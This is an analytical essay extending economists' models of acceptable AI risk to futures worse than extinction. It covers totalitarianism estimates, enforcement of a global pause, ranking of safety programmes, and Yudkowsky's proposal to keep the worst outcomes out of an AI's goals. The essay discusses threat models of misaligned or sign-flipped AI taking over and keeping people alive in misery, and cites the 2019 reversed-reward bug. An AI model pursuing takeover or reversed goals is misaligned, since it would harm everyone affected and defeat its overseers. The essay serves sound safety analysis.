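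80,000 Hours puts the risk of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century below 1%. An older version of its article described Caplan's 5% as the risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism and judged the real risk to be much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would not last forever. But Caplan's estimate is for totalitarianism that lasts at least a thousand years, so some of the disagreement comes from the difference in definition.

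The newer estimate multiplies several probabilities. If AI makes permanent rule possible and someone attempts it, 80,000 Hours gives the attempt a 5% chance of success. Its overall estimate is below 1%, which implies a chance below 20% that both conditions hold. A reader who considered both conditions certain would get 5%. 80,000 Hours describes its numbers as very uncertain, and the 5% is low partly because the organization expects the rest of the world to resist.

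Both estimates leave out regimes that last only a few generations. Such regimes matter a lot in economic models because of discounting. At the 2% rate Jones uses, the first hundred years carry 86% of the weight of all future time. A world dictatorship that began now and lasted a century would therefore be 86% as bad as one that lasted forever, and it would be more likely. North Korea's ruling family has already held power for more than 75 years.

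The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that the total probability of s-risks may be fairly high even if each scenario is unlikely, because there are many scenarios and only one has to happen. With ten independent scenarios at 1% each, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.6%. But the scenarios are not independent, since several require digital minds to be capable of suffering. If all ten required this, the chance of digital minds being able to suffer were 10%, and each scenario then had an independent 10% chance of happening, each would still be 1% likely overall, but the chance of at least one would fall to 6.5%. Dividing one scenario into two also lengthens the list without raising the total probability.

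The Center on Long-Term Risk gives no probability of its own. It reports that some prominent members of the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good, expected a million times as much future happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor thought that ratio was far too high but agreed that expected happiness probably exceeds expected suffering. They also said that a few extremely good futures account for most of the expected happiness, so the future is less likely to be positive than the average suggests.

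Surveys of experts do not necessarily separate outcomes worse than extinction from extinction itself. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked more than 2,700 AI researchers about the long-run effects of AI that could outperform people at every task. The worst answer available was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", so someone worried about permanent tyranny would have had to include it there. The median respondent gave this answer a 5% probability. The median was also 5% for another question, which combined human extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute defined extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000, which would exclude a dictatorship that kept billions of people alive in misery.

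These surveys therefore cannot show what share of the total risk comes from futures worse than death, which a growth-risk model would need. As a rough calculation, if a quarter of permanent world dictatorships were worse than extinction, the 80,000 Hours estimate would imply a probability below 0.25% for such a dictatorship over the next century. That is less than a twentieth of the 5% that the median AI researcher gave to extremely bad outcomes. The quarter is an assumption, and the figure leaves out threats, digital suffering and AI systems with nearly right goals.

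## How much risk is acceptable once welfare can fall below death?

The acceptable risk falls, by an amount that depends on how bad the worst outcomes are and what share of catastrophes they make up. If a tenth of AI catastrophes left people in a permanent state as far below death as ordinary life is above it, the one-off cutoffs in Jones's second model would fall by less than a tenth. If that state were a hundred times as far below death, most of the cutoffs would shrink by a factor of between seven and eleven. The calculations below, which are new and not from Jones's papers, add such an outcome to each of his models and keep his parameters.

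### A running risk of something worse

In Jones's first model, each year of running AI raises consumption by g = 10% and carries a probability δ of extinction. We can add a yearly probability σ of entering a permanent state in which everyone has a utility of −d a year, with death still at zero. The population is the same size in every future where people survive, including this one, and both risks end when the planner switches the AI off.

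The probability that neither catastrophe has happened after T years is

S = e^(−(δ+σ)T).

The probability that one of them has happened is 1 − S, and a fraction σ / (δ + σ) of those cases are the bad state. Expected welfare is therefore

EU = (N / ρ) × [ S · u(c) − d · (1 − S) · σ / (δ + σ) ].

Setting d to zero gives back Jones's own formula, with the two risks added together.

Suppose nothing has gone wrong so far and the planner considers running the AI a little longer. Per year of extra running, people gain consumption worth

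g · c · u′(c).

They also risk losing the life they have, whichever catastrophe happens:

(δ + σ) · u(c).

If the catastrophe is the bad state, they lose a further d, because they end up below death instead of at it:

σ · d.

The planner stops when the gain equals the two losses:

g · c · u′(c) = (δ + σ) · u(c) + σ · d.

Dividing both sides by c · u′(c) turns u(c) into v(c), the value of a year of life in years' consumption, and turns d into v(c) · d / u(c). The stopping rule is then

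g = v(c) × [ δ + σ(1 + d / u(c)) ].

Without the bad state, the rule was g = v(c) × δ. With it, each percentage point of σ counts as 1 + d/u(c) percentage points of extinction risk, where d is how far the bad state is below death and u(c) is how far life today is above it. If the two distances are equal (d = 6), each point of σ counts as 2 points of extinction risk. If d is 40, each point counts as 7.7.

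Jones's example has a total risk of 1% a year. Suppose a tenth of that is a risk of the bad state, so that δ is 0.9% and σ is 0.1%. The table shows how long the planner runs the AI and the total probability of catastrophe she accepts.

| Utility of the bad state | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as death) | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4.4% | 2.4 years, 2.4% |
| −6 | 34 years, 29% | 3.7 years, 3.6% | 2.0 years, 1.9% |
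| −20 | 20 years, 18% | 2.0 years, 2.0% | 1.1 years, 1.1% |
| −40 or lower | Never starts | Never starts | Never starts |

In the logarithmic case, each unit of d reduces the planner's 40 years by exactly one. At the higher values of γ, the number of years starts much lower and falls in roughly the same proportion.

The last row is the same for every γ because the decision to start depends only on conditions today, which Jones calibrates to be the same under all three utility functions. The risk of losing ordinary life already offsets 6 percentage points of the 10% gain, which leaves 4 points to cover the additional loss, σ × d. When σ is 0.1%, that loss reaches 4 points at d = 40.

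By the same calculation, the planner would refuse to start once d reached 8 if the bad state made up half of the total risk, or 400 if it made up a hundredth. At a total risk of 1.5% a year, Jones's planner would still turn the AI on, but the margin would be so small that she would refuse if a bad state at −6.7 made up a tenth of that risk.

Population and the discount rate still cancel out, but only because the bad state lasts forever and contains as many people as the alternatives. If it contained ten times as many, d would count ten times as much. If it eventually ended in extinction, the discount rate would matter again, because a planner who discounts heavily cares mostly about the early years, when people would still be alive in the bad state.

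### A single throw with three outcomes

In Jones's second model, the planner either adopts AI or declines, and adoption carries a one-off probability p of catastrophe. Let s be the share of that probability that is worse than death, and let k be how bad the outcome is as a multiple of U₀, the welfare expected without AI. A k of 1 means that the outcome is as far below extinction as an ordinary future is above it. The planner adopts AI if

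(1 − p) · U_AI − p · s · k · U₀ > U₀.

Collecting the terms that contain p on one side gives

U_AI − U₀ > p · (U_AI + s · k · U₀),

so the new cutoff is

p* = (U_AI − U₀) / (U_AI + s · k · U₀).

Jones's cutoff, p0, is 1 − U₀/U_AI, which means that U₀/U_AI is 1 − p0. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by U_AI then gives the new cutoff in terms of the old one:

p* = p0 / (1 + s · k · (1 − p0)).

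The formula gives the same result as the earlier example, in which a person placed a good future at 100, life today at 60 and a dystopia at −200. Her p0 was 40%. The dystopia is 200/60 = 3.33 times as far below death as her life is above it, and s is 1 because every failure leads to the dystopia. The acceptable risk is therefore 0.4 / (1 + 3.33 × 0.6), or 13%.

With s at 10%, and starting from the cutoffs that Jones published, the formula gives these results:

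| Case | Death floor (p0) | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost logarithmic (γ = 1.01), 10% growth | 35% | 32.9% | 21.2% | 4.7% |
| Almost logarithmic, singularity | 93.4% | 92.8% | 87.6% | 56.3% |
| γ = 2, 10% growth | 4.9% | 4.5% | 2.5% | 0.47% |
| γ = 2, singularity | 7.1% | 6.5% | 3.7% | 0.69% |
| γ = 2, 10% growth, mortality halved | 29% | 27.1% | 17.0% | 3.6% |

The share s and the badness k affect the cutoff only through their product. A 10% share of outcomes with a badness of 10 has the same effect as a 1% share with a badness of 100, so a planner cannot ignore an outcome just because its share of the risk is small. The cutoff halves when s × k reaches 1 / (1 − p0). For γ = 2 with 10% growth, this threshold is 1.05, so a 10% share would need a badness of about 10.5. In the almost logarithmic case, the same share would need a badness of 15.

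Often it is more convenient to keep the probabilities of extinction and of the bad state apart, since people estimate them in different ways. With e for the probability of extinction and w for the probability of the bad state, the planner adopts AI if

e + w · (1 + k · (1 − p0)) < p0.

The cutoff p0 limits a weighted sum of the two risks. Each percentage point of extinction risk counts as one point, and each percentage point of risk of the bad state counts as 1 + k(1 − p0) points. For γ = 2 and 10% growth, the latter weight is about 2 when k is 1, 10.5 when k is 10 and 96 when k is 100.

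Suppose adopting AI brought a 0.25% chance of a permanent dictatorship worse than death, the upper end of the rough calculation based on 80,000 Hours' estimate. With k at 1, this would use up 0.5 of the 4.9 points, leaving room for a 4.4% risk of extinction. With k at 10, it would use up 2.6 points and leave 2.3%. With k at 100, it would use up 24 points, nearly five times the 4.9 available, and the planner would reject AI even if it carried no risk of extinction. The almost logarithmic planner, who starts with 35 points, would still have 18 left.

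### Why more wealth does not make up for it

When γ is above 1, extra wealth can raise utility by only a limited amount, but utility can fall without limit. With logarithmic utility, multiplying a person's consumption by ten adds 2.3 to her utility, and dividing it by ten subtracts 2.3. With γ = 2, the same changes add 0.9 and subtract 9. With γ = 3, they add about 0.5 and subtract nearly 50.

The steep lower part of these curves is not a reliable guide to welfare in poverty, let alone under tyranny. The calculations above don't use it because they set the utility of the bad state directly. The upper limit on utility is enough to cause the asymmetry. With γ = 2, growth can add at most 1 to today's utility of 6, whereas extinction takes away 6 and a state at −60 takes away 66.

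Suppose AI carries a 10% chance of that state, makes the survivors richer at once, and brings no other risk. To make up for it, the planner needs

0.9 × u(c) + 0.1 × (−60) ≥ 6,

so the survivors must have a utility of at least 13.3. With logarithmic utility, they reach it when consumption is about 1,500 times today's level. That would take a little over 70 years at 10% growth. With γ = 2, they can never reach it. Even if AI gave the survivors infinite wealth, the planner would accept at most a 1.5% chance of the bad state, compared with 14% if failure meant extinction.

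The same thing happens in the table of one-off cutoffs when a singularity replaces 10% growth. With k at 100, the almost logarithmic planner's cutoff rises from 4.7% to 56%, because the gain is now large enough to outweigh a very bad outcome. With γ = 2, it rises from 0.47% to 0.69%. With γ at 1 or below, the cutoff for a singularity stays at 100% for any finite k. Infinite consumption would then justify any risk of a permanent dystopia short of certainty, which is another reason to prefer a γ above 1, as Jones does.

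A planner who has γ above 1 and treats death as the worst outcome may look cautious, since her cutoff is only 4.9%. But her caution comes entirely from how little she can gain, so it does not protect her if she is wrong about how much she can lose. When p0 is small, the formula gives a cutoff close to p0 / (1 + s · k), so s · k has almost its full effect in lowering the cutoff. When p0 is large, the great value of the good future offsets part of that effect.

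### Longer lives in both directions

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk in both Jones's and Bostrom's models. In Bostrom's, a successful launch raises life expectancy from 40 to 1,400 years, so launching is acceptable at any risk of death below 97%. Both results assume that only good lives get longer.

In Bostrom's calculation, suppose that a share s of failures leaves people alive for the same 1,400 years, in a state B times as bad as the good future is good. The launch raises expected welfare if

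(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × s × B × 1,400 > 40,

which simplifies to

x < 97% / (1 + s · B).

If a tenth of failures leave people worse off than dead, and the bad years are as bad as the good years are good, the highest acceptable risk falls to 88%. If the bad years are ten times as bad, it falls to 49%.

The cutoff depends mostly on how long the bad life lasts. Suppose a tenth of failures made the victims suffer for only 40 years. If each of those years were as bad as an ordinary year is good, the cutoff would still be 97%, and if each were ten times as bad, it would fall only to 94%. A bad life of 1,400 years has a k of 35 in the one-off formula even if each year is only as bad as an ordinary year is good, because k compares those years with the 40 that a person has without AI.

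The 97% cutoff also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. At the 3% discount rate that Bostrom uses in several of his timing models, 1,400 years of life have a present value of 33 years, and an ordinary remaining life has a present value of 18. The cutoff for launching now instead of never is then 44%. If a tenth of failures are worse than death, it falls to 40% when the bad years are as bad as the good ones are good, and to 22% when they are ten times as bad. If AI adds just 20 years to life, the cutoff is 33% when no failure is worse than death, and 30% and 17% in the other two cases.

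Bostrom's remark that people might tolerate up to a 100% chance of a misaligned superintelligence is more fragile. In the earlier example, a 10% chance that such an AI would give people 1,400 ordinary years was enough to justify a launch. But if there is also a more than 7.1% chance that the AI keeps people alive for as long in a state as bad as those years are good, the expected total drops below 40 years and the launch is no longer worthwhile. The argument holds only if the misaligned AI is clearly more likely to treat survivors well than badly.

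In Jones's model, the effect of longer lives is smaller but has the same source. The table above kept k fixed, which assumes that people in a dystopia would not benefit from the medical progress. If they also lived twice as long, the lower discount rate (1.5% a year instead of 2%) would make each unit of misery count for a third more. The 29% cutoff would then fall to 14.9% instead of 17.0% where k had been 10, and to 2.8% instead of 3.6% where k had been 100.

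The gap widens when the discount rate is low enough to give distant generations nearly full weight. With a singularity, γ = 2 and halved mortality, Jones's planner then accepts a risk of up to 91%. If a tenth of that risk were of a dystopia with equally long lives, the cutoff would be 84% if its people had a utility of −6 a year, and 49% if they had −60. The ceiling on utility does not limit the harm from prolonging misery because that harm, like the gains from longer lives, is in the same units as extinction risk.

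### A debtor with nothing more to lose

Economists have studied a similar mistake in the law of accidents. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models people who might injure others as they decide whether to take up a risky activity and how careful to be. A court makes them pay for the harm they cause, but it cannot collect more than they own. An injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000, since either would leave him with nothing.

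Shavell illustrates the consequences with an electricity company that has $100 million in assets and is considering building a nuclear power plant. Suppose the plant would earn the company $1 million more than a coal-fired one, but has a one in a thousand chance of causing a $5 billion accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so society would be better off without the plant. But the company can lose no more than its assets, so it expects to pay only $100,000 for accidents and builds the plant.

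A planner who gives every outcome worse than death a value of zero can accept too much risk. With γ = 2 and 10% growth, welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with it, so success brings a gain of 16.7. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 3%. If every catastrophe has a value of zero, the expected loss is 3% of 341.7, or about 10, and the planner adopts AI. Now suppose a tenth of catastrophes have a welfare of −3,250, which is ten times as far below zero as welfare without AI is above it. They add an expected loss of 3% × 10% × 3,250, or about 10. The total loss of about 20 is more than the gain, so the planner should decline.

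The comparison also helps to distinguish the harmless choice of a zero point from the assumption that nothing can fall below it. Shavell sets the utility of having no wealth at zero, as Jones does with death. The distortion in Shavell's model comes from the rule that an injurer's wealth after an accident can't fall below zero, even if he owes more than he has. A growth-risk model that treats a dystopia as a kind of extinction puts the same limit on welfare. The limit is accurate for people who could escape by dying, as it is for a debtor who can go bankrupt, but everyone else could end up worse off than dead.

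Shavell found that injurers with too few assets to cover the harm they cause take up risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. The second mistake applies to spending on AI safety. If the chance of a catastrophe is inversely proportional to spending on prevention, the best amount to spend is proportional to the square root of the loss. In the example with a 3% risk, a planner who ignored losses beyond death would put the average loss from a catastrophe at 342 instead of 667, and would spend about 28% too little.

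A planner with a death floor would also put no value on a safeguard whose only effect is to turn a permanent dystopia into extinction. Shavell notes that, similarly, when an injurer with $30,000 buys full insurance against a $100,000 liability, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses he would never have borne, so he may sensibly refuse to buy it. In the running model with γ = 2 and a bad state at −6, the safeguard would let a planner without the floor use AI for 4.5 years instead of 3.7. A planner with the floor would use it for 4.5 years with or without the safeguard.

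One of Shavell's remedies is to require injurers to buy full insurance. If the insurer charges a premium equal to the expected harm, the company in the example would have to pay $5 million to run a plant that earns it $1 million, so it doesn't build it. The planner's equivalent is to put the missing term, p · s · k · U₀, back into the sum.

The two cases differ in who bears the loss. The electricity company's neighbours suffer any harm that its assets don't cover, so ignoring that harm is in the company's interest. Jones's planner has only the interests of the people whose welfare she adds up, and they would live in the dystopia, so ignoring their loss benefits nobody in the model.

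Treating death as the worst outcome causes the largest error for people who have little to lose. In Shavell's model, injurers whose assets are small enough take no care. In Bostrom's model, the cutoff for acceptable risk of failure approaches 100% for someone whose life is barely better than death. If a tenth of failures meant 1,400 years as bad as the good future is good, that person's cutoff would be 91%. If those years were ten times as bad, it would be 50%, almost the same as the 49% for a person with an ordinary life.

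## Does counting these outcomes always argue for slowing down?

Counting outcomes worse than death does not always argue for slowing down, because a world that gives up advanced AI could also end in permanent tyranny or mass suffering. If a successful AI would have prevented that, counting these outcomes can raise the acceptable level of AI risk. The direction depends on whether AI makes these futures more or less likely overall. Similarly, a worldwide pause might prevent a dystopia run by AI, but enforcing it could take enough policing to create another kind.

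### The danger of going without AI

Jones's planner compares AI with a future in which nothing else goes badly wrong. Bostrom argues that no such safe baseline exists. He writes that without superintelligence, 170,000 people will keep dying every day, people and animals will keep suffering, and the danger from other powerful technologies seems likely to grow. Houlden notes that the discount rate in Jones's first model could stand for the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI. But that rate is the same with or without AI, so the planner doesn't count any reduction in those other risks that AI might bring.

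Let q be the probability that a world without AI ends in a permanent state worse than death, and suppose that AI removes this danger if it goes well. U₀ is now welfare without AI if the bad state never arrives. The planner adopts AI if

(1 − p) · U_AI − p · s · k · U₀ > (1 − q) · U₀ − q · k · U₀.

A planner with a death floor values both bad states at zero, so the two terms containing k disappear. Her cutoff is

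p0 = 1 − (1 − q) · U₀ / U_AI.

Without the floor, the cutoff is

p* = (p0 + q · k · U₀/U_AI) / (1 + s · k · U₀/U_AI),

which is higher than p0 if and only if

q > s · p0.

At a total risk of p0, AI adds a chance s · p0 of the bad state and removes a chance q. If q is larger than s · p0, a higher badness k strengthens the case for AI. The value of k affects only the size of the change, not its direction.

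If γ = 2, growth is 10%, k = 10 and a tenth of AI catastrophes are worse than death, a planner who keeps the floor accepts a 4.9% risk from AI. Her cutoff rises to 5.8% if AI would also remove a 1% chance (q) of a worse-than-death outcome, because she counts that outcome as extinction. At a 5.8% risk, AI would create only a 0.58% chance of such an outcome, less than the 1% it removes, so dropping the floor raises the cutoff further, to 7.9%. These figures are new calculations based on Jones's parameters, and he does not consider this case.

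| Chance of the bad state without AI (q) | Cutoff with the death floor | Cutoff without it, k = 10 | Cutoff without it, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.25% | 5.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| 0.5% | 5.4% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.8% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| 2% | 6.8% | 13.2% | 18.7% |

The effect of counting these outcomes reverses when q is about 0.54%. For planners who expect more from AI, q must be larger for the effect to reverse, because they accept more risk and so expose people to more dystopia. In the almost logarithmic case, q would have to exceed 3.7%. For very large k, the cutoff approaches q/s, where the planner simply chooses whichever path has the smaller chance of the bad state.

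Caplan's guess about lasting world totalitarianism is equivalent to about 0.5% a century, which is close to the turning point for γ = 2. But if only a quarter of those regimes were worse than death, q would be about 0.13%, and dropping the floor would still lower the cutoff. These estimates are far too rough to settle the question, and they leave out other kinds of mass suffering.

The result also depends on AI removing the danger when it goes well. If success removed only half of the 1% danger, the cutoff would be about 5.4% with the floor and 5.3% without it.

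A planner who can wait has less reason to worry about q. At 0.5% a century, ten years' delay adds a risk of only 0.05%. Suppose AI launched today has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and a tenth of catastrophes are worse than death. Delay would then lower the overall risk of dystopia if research in that time cut the risk from AI by more than a tenth. The danger of going without AI is a good argument against giving it up forever but a weak one against going slowly, unless slowing down creates dangers of its own.

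### Could a pause become permanent?

A worldwide halt would need a lot of enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that could last for decades. Governments would locate and monitor AI chips, including those already sold, limit the training of large models, and restrict research that could make AI more capable. To check compliance, they would gather intelligence, interview researchers, and protect whistleblowers. They would press countries outside the agreement with export controls, then sanctions, and if necessary other means of disrupting their work. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes a similar treaty whose possible penalties include destroying infrastructure.

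Monitoring would also get harder over time. According to the treaty proposal, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen about threefold each year. After ten years at that rate, two chips could do what 100,000 do now. Inspectors who began with a few hundred data centres would eventually have to watch home computers, which the proposal describes as possibly infeasible and certainly undesirable. The proposal would restrict research mainly to stop this trend. Otto and Koopmanschap (2026), in *Is a pause enforceable?*, suggest that every policy may have a breakdown point, a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it.

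Some critics think a pause would fail, and would be dangerous if it succeeded. In *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), the Internet Governance Project doubts that rival states would trust each other enough to stop, and says a working pause would mean systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that even a successful global pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

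Caplan raised a broader version of this worry before anyone proposed a treaty on superintelligence. In a passage that Econlib reproduced, he wrote that exaggerated fears of doomsday might become the justification for a world government, and that uniting the world against a threat could be more dangerous than the threat itself. He drew on the history of totalitarian movements, which often treated problems as intolerable when doing little about them would have been better. But he added that he had never lost sleep over the possibility.

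Bostrom has defended the opposite position for some dangers. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that people may eventually invent something that lets a small group destroy a city or kill billions as easily as some people now make simple explosives. Preventing every attack might require close monitoring of everyone and a world authority able to make all governments cooperate. He imagines a device worn around the neck that sends video and sound to an AI, which alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person a year, monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom accepts that a despot could use such a system to crush resistance. He says some added risk of totalitarianism might still be worth taking, but he reaches no overall verdict. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* replies that giving a global government this much power would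 probably increase existential risk overall.

Bostrom imagines surveillance as a response to weapons that anyone could make in a kitchen. Training the most capable AI still takes large numbers of specialized chips, which inspectors can count without reading anyone's messages. The treaty proposal compares the task to nuclear inspections and export controls, and says that narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency would reduce the potential for abuse. This is a reasonable answer as long as dangerous training requires many chips. Critics have a stronger case about the later years of a long halt, if some research continues despite the restrictions and monitoring has to cover ever smaller computers.

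Supporters of a pause also argue that AI is the greater source of tyranny. The treaty proposal says that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world, and others would have few ways to stop them from making their rule permanent. According to 80,000 Hours, AI-powered weapons and surveillance could let a totalitarian regime last indefinitely. A pause would also deny governments these tools.

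Bostrom thinks different kinds of pause carry different dangers. A leading developer could use its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This needs no enforcement and ends when a rival catches up, but he thinks current leads are only a few months. A national moratorium that exempts the military could move AI into less open institutions and make a coup easier. An international ban with good inspections might avoid that, but it would be more likely to become permanent because it would stop AI development everywhere. He sees fewer risks in a limited agreement under which the United States and China would suspend their largest training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors verify compliance.

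*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) suggests that major treaties include clauses requiring governments to renew them, and that international limits on AI could give people more time before they make irreversible decisions. It also illustrates how a world government could do more harm than good even if it was far better than extinction. Suppose such a government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would make the future 5% less valuable forever by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. It would then lower the expected value of the future from 99% to 95% of its full value, even though nobody living under it would have a life worse than death.

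The possibility of a dystopia makes the terms of a pause stricter still. Suppose that a pause would halve both of AI's risks, from 10% to 5% for extinction and from 1% to 0.5% for dystopia, but would add a probability t that its enforcers establish a permanent tyranny. Let B be how bad any dystopia is, as a multiple of how good the good future is. Leaving aside the cost of delay, the pause is worthwhile if

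t < (5.5% + B × 0.5%) / (1 + B).

With a death floor, B is zero and the planner accepts up to a 5.5% chance that the pause leads to tyranny. She accepts up to 3% if B is 1, and just under 1% if B is 10. However large B gets, the limit stays above 0.5%, the amount by which the pause reduces the risk of an AI dystopia. Someone who thinks that inspecting chips has a 0.1% chance of causing lasting tyranny should therefore support this pause however bad a dystopia would be, while someone who puts the chance at 6% should reject it even with the death floor.

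### Which safety measures come first

Counting worse outcomes can also change the ranking of safety measures that don't affect the pace of AI development. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and a 1% risk of dystopia. One programme would cut the extinction risk to 8%. Another, at the same cost, would cut the dystopia risk to 0.5%, perhaps by making it harder for one company or government to control AI on its own.

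The first programme shifts 2 percentage points of probability from extinction to good futures, for a gain of 2. The second shifts half a point from dystopia to good futures. Each point shifted from dystopia gains the value of a good future, 1, and avoids a loss of B, so the total gain is 0.5 × (1 + B). The first programme is better if B is less than 3.

The table gives the gain from these and two other measures, in percentage points of the good future.

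| Measure | Death floor (B = 0) | B = 1 | B = 4 | B = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut extinction risk from 10% to 8% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Cut dystopia risk from 1% to 0.5% | 0.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Turn 2 points of extinction into 80% good futures and 20% dystopias | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Turn half a point of dystopia into extinction | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 |

The third measure could be a method that reliably makes AI systems care whether people survive, but less reliably makes them care how people live. A planner with a death floor would never object to it, since it only replaces extinction with outcomes she considers at least as good. Without the floor, it helps only if B is below 4, because the four good futures it produces for each dystopia have to compensate for that dystopia.

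These comparisons assume that each programme reduces risk by the stated amount, but people know much less about how to prevent a dystopia than about how to prevent an AI from killing everyone. If the dystopia programme cut the risk by only 0.05 points, B would have to exceed 39 for it to beat the extinction programme. A severe enough outcome can justify work to prevent it even when it is unlikely, but only if the work changes its probability.

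### When alignment almost succeeds

Alignment means getting an AI to pursue what its designers or users want. Some s-risk researchers worry that partial success at this could be worse than failure, because an AI with no interest in people would probably kill them, while one with nearly right or exactly reversed goals might keep them alive in terrible conditions.

A 2019 bug at OpenAI that reversed a language model's reward shows how this might happen. Daniel Ziegler and his co-authors explained in their paper on training language models with human preferences that a reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish. But the bug also reversed the penalty that kept the model's text close to ordinary language, so the model stayed fluent. Human raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the reversed reward trained the model to write it.

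The incident is better evidence of how such an error can happen than of how likely it is. It involved a small text-generating model, and the problem was obvious in the output. Developers of a much more powerful system would probably train and test many weaker versions first, and a complete reversal is easy to spot in a system that cannot hide it. An error that appeared only after launch, or a subtler distortion of human values, would be harder to catch.

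Most near misses would also be less extreme than a reversal. An AI that had learned almost everything people value might create a world that was dull or oddly restricted but still worth living in. The earlier measure, which turns extinction into 80% good futures and 20% dystopias, helps only if B is below 4. If half of those dystopias were only dull, with a value of 0.3 compared with 1 for the good future, the measure would help as long as B was below 8.3. If further research raised the share of good futures to 98% and left 2% as dystopias, the limit on B would rise to 49.

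The worry is therefore a reason to finish alignment research and to test specifically for the errors that produce the worst futures. It would be a reason to stop the research only if researchers were likely to get stuck partway, the people launching AI would go ahead anyway, and a large share of the near misses were worse than death. Someone who expects all of this should prefer that nobody launch the AI, since that avoids both extinction and dystopia.

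### Keeping the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals

Designers might also make a near miss less dangerous by limiting what the AI knows about human values. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. He proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that could have such effects, so that no single mistake could turn one into the other.

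An AI with a complete and correct description of human values, V, would violate this principle, because reversing one sign would make it maximize −V. An AI that maximizes V would also be vulnerable to blackmail, since the most serious threat anyone could make would be to bring about the worst outcome under V.

Designers could try to solve this with a decoy, by telling the AI that the worst thing in the universe is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless code written on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these papers, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. A blackmailer would threaten to print them. But Yudkowsky thinks the AI would remove the decoy when it designed its successor. Nobody would produce the papers unless an AI's goals mentioned them, so the AI could prevent the supposed catastrophe by leaving them out of its successor's goals.

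He prefers to build an early AI that performs limited tasks, makes no large changes without its operators' approval, and never receives a full description of human values. People labeling its training examples could give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". An AI trained this way would lack the information to aim for anything worse than death, even if the sign of its objective were reversed.

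He doesn't think designers can keep such a distance from extinction. Any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it, just as a calculator that gives 34 is close to one that gives −34. Designers have to prevent such errors as best they can. Futures worse than death are a much smaller set of outcomes, and designers can stay well away from them.

Yudkowsky's proposal makes death the worst outcome in the AI's own goals. This can make sense even though doing the same in an analyst's model is a mistake, because an AI acts on its goals and, if something reverses them, will search for whatever ranks lowest. An economist's model only helps people decide what to build, and no machine tries to bring about the model's worst outcome.

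An analyst with a death floor would also see no benefit in Yudkowsky's precaution of leaving part of human values out of an AI's goal. Suppose that a full description of human values creates a 0.1% chance that the goal is reversed and leads to a dystopia, and that with the precaution the same error leads to extinction instead. Suppose also that the restricted AI is less useful, which lowers the chance of a good future by 0.5 percentage points and raises the chance of extinction by as much. Under a death floor, the precaution loses 0.5 and gains nothing. Without the floor, it gains 0.1 × B, so it is worthwhile if B is more than 5.

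The precaution has another drawback besides making the AI less useful. An AI that treats death and every worse fate as equally bad has no reason to prefer a quick death to a lifetime of torture if it ever had to choose between them for someone. The people who supervise it would have to make that distinction themselves, which is another reason to limit what it does without approval.

### Extinction as the lesser evil

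For people who give suffering much more weight than happiness, extinction may be better than many futures that most people would call good. Suppose a future contains happiness H and suffering S, and a unit of suffering counts m times as much as a unit of happiness. The future is then worth H − mS, which is worse than extinction if m exceeds H/S. In the example from Althaus and Gloor, with 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, all feeling with equal intensity, m would have to exceed ten billion. For people who think happiness can't make up for torture at all, a future is worse than extinction however many happy beings it contains, if the unhappy ones suffer severely enough.

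A limit on how good the future can be can lead in the same direction, depending on what it applies to. *Beyond Existential Risk* discusses a theory that adds up everyone's wellbeing and then applies a function with an upper limit to the total. Under that theory, the future with 10³⁵ happy beings is close to the best possible one, because the total is enormous and positive. But if the limit applied only to happiness, at 100 for example, and suffering counted in full, the same future would be worth 100 − 10²⁵. Almost any civilization large enough to spread through space would then rank below extinction, since some of its members would suffer.

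In Jones's second model, such a planner would give both U₀ and U_AI negative values, and so would welcome a higher risk of extinction. The same result occurs when a modeller forgets the constant in the utility function, but here it would reflect the planner's moral conviction.

In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart turned this kind of conclusion into an objection. If minimizing suffering were the only goal, a ruler who could destroy humanity instantly and painlessly would have a duty to do it. Most people find this monstrous, but they can reject it for different reasons. The victims have not consented, and nearly all of them want to live. Killing might be wrong even when it prevents suffering. Or happiness might be able to compensate for suffering, in which case the premise is false. The first two reasons concern what people may do to each other, so someone who weights suffering heavily can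 accept them and still think an empty world would be better.

Human extinction would also not necessarily end suffering. Wild animals would remain, with nobody left to help them, and an AI that had killed everyone might create vast numbers of suffering digital minds. For a person concerned only with suffering, an AI takeover might therefore be worse than survival under a decent government, where people who cared about suffering could reduce it.

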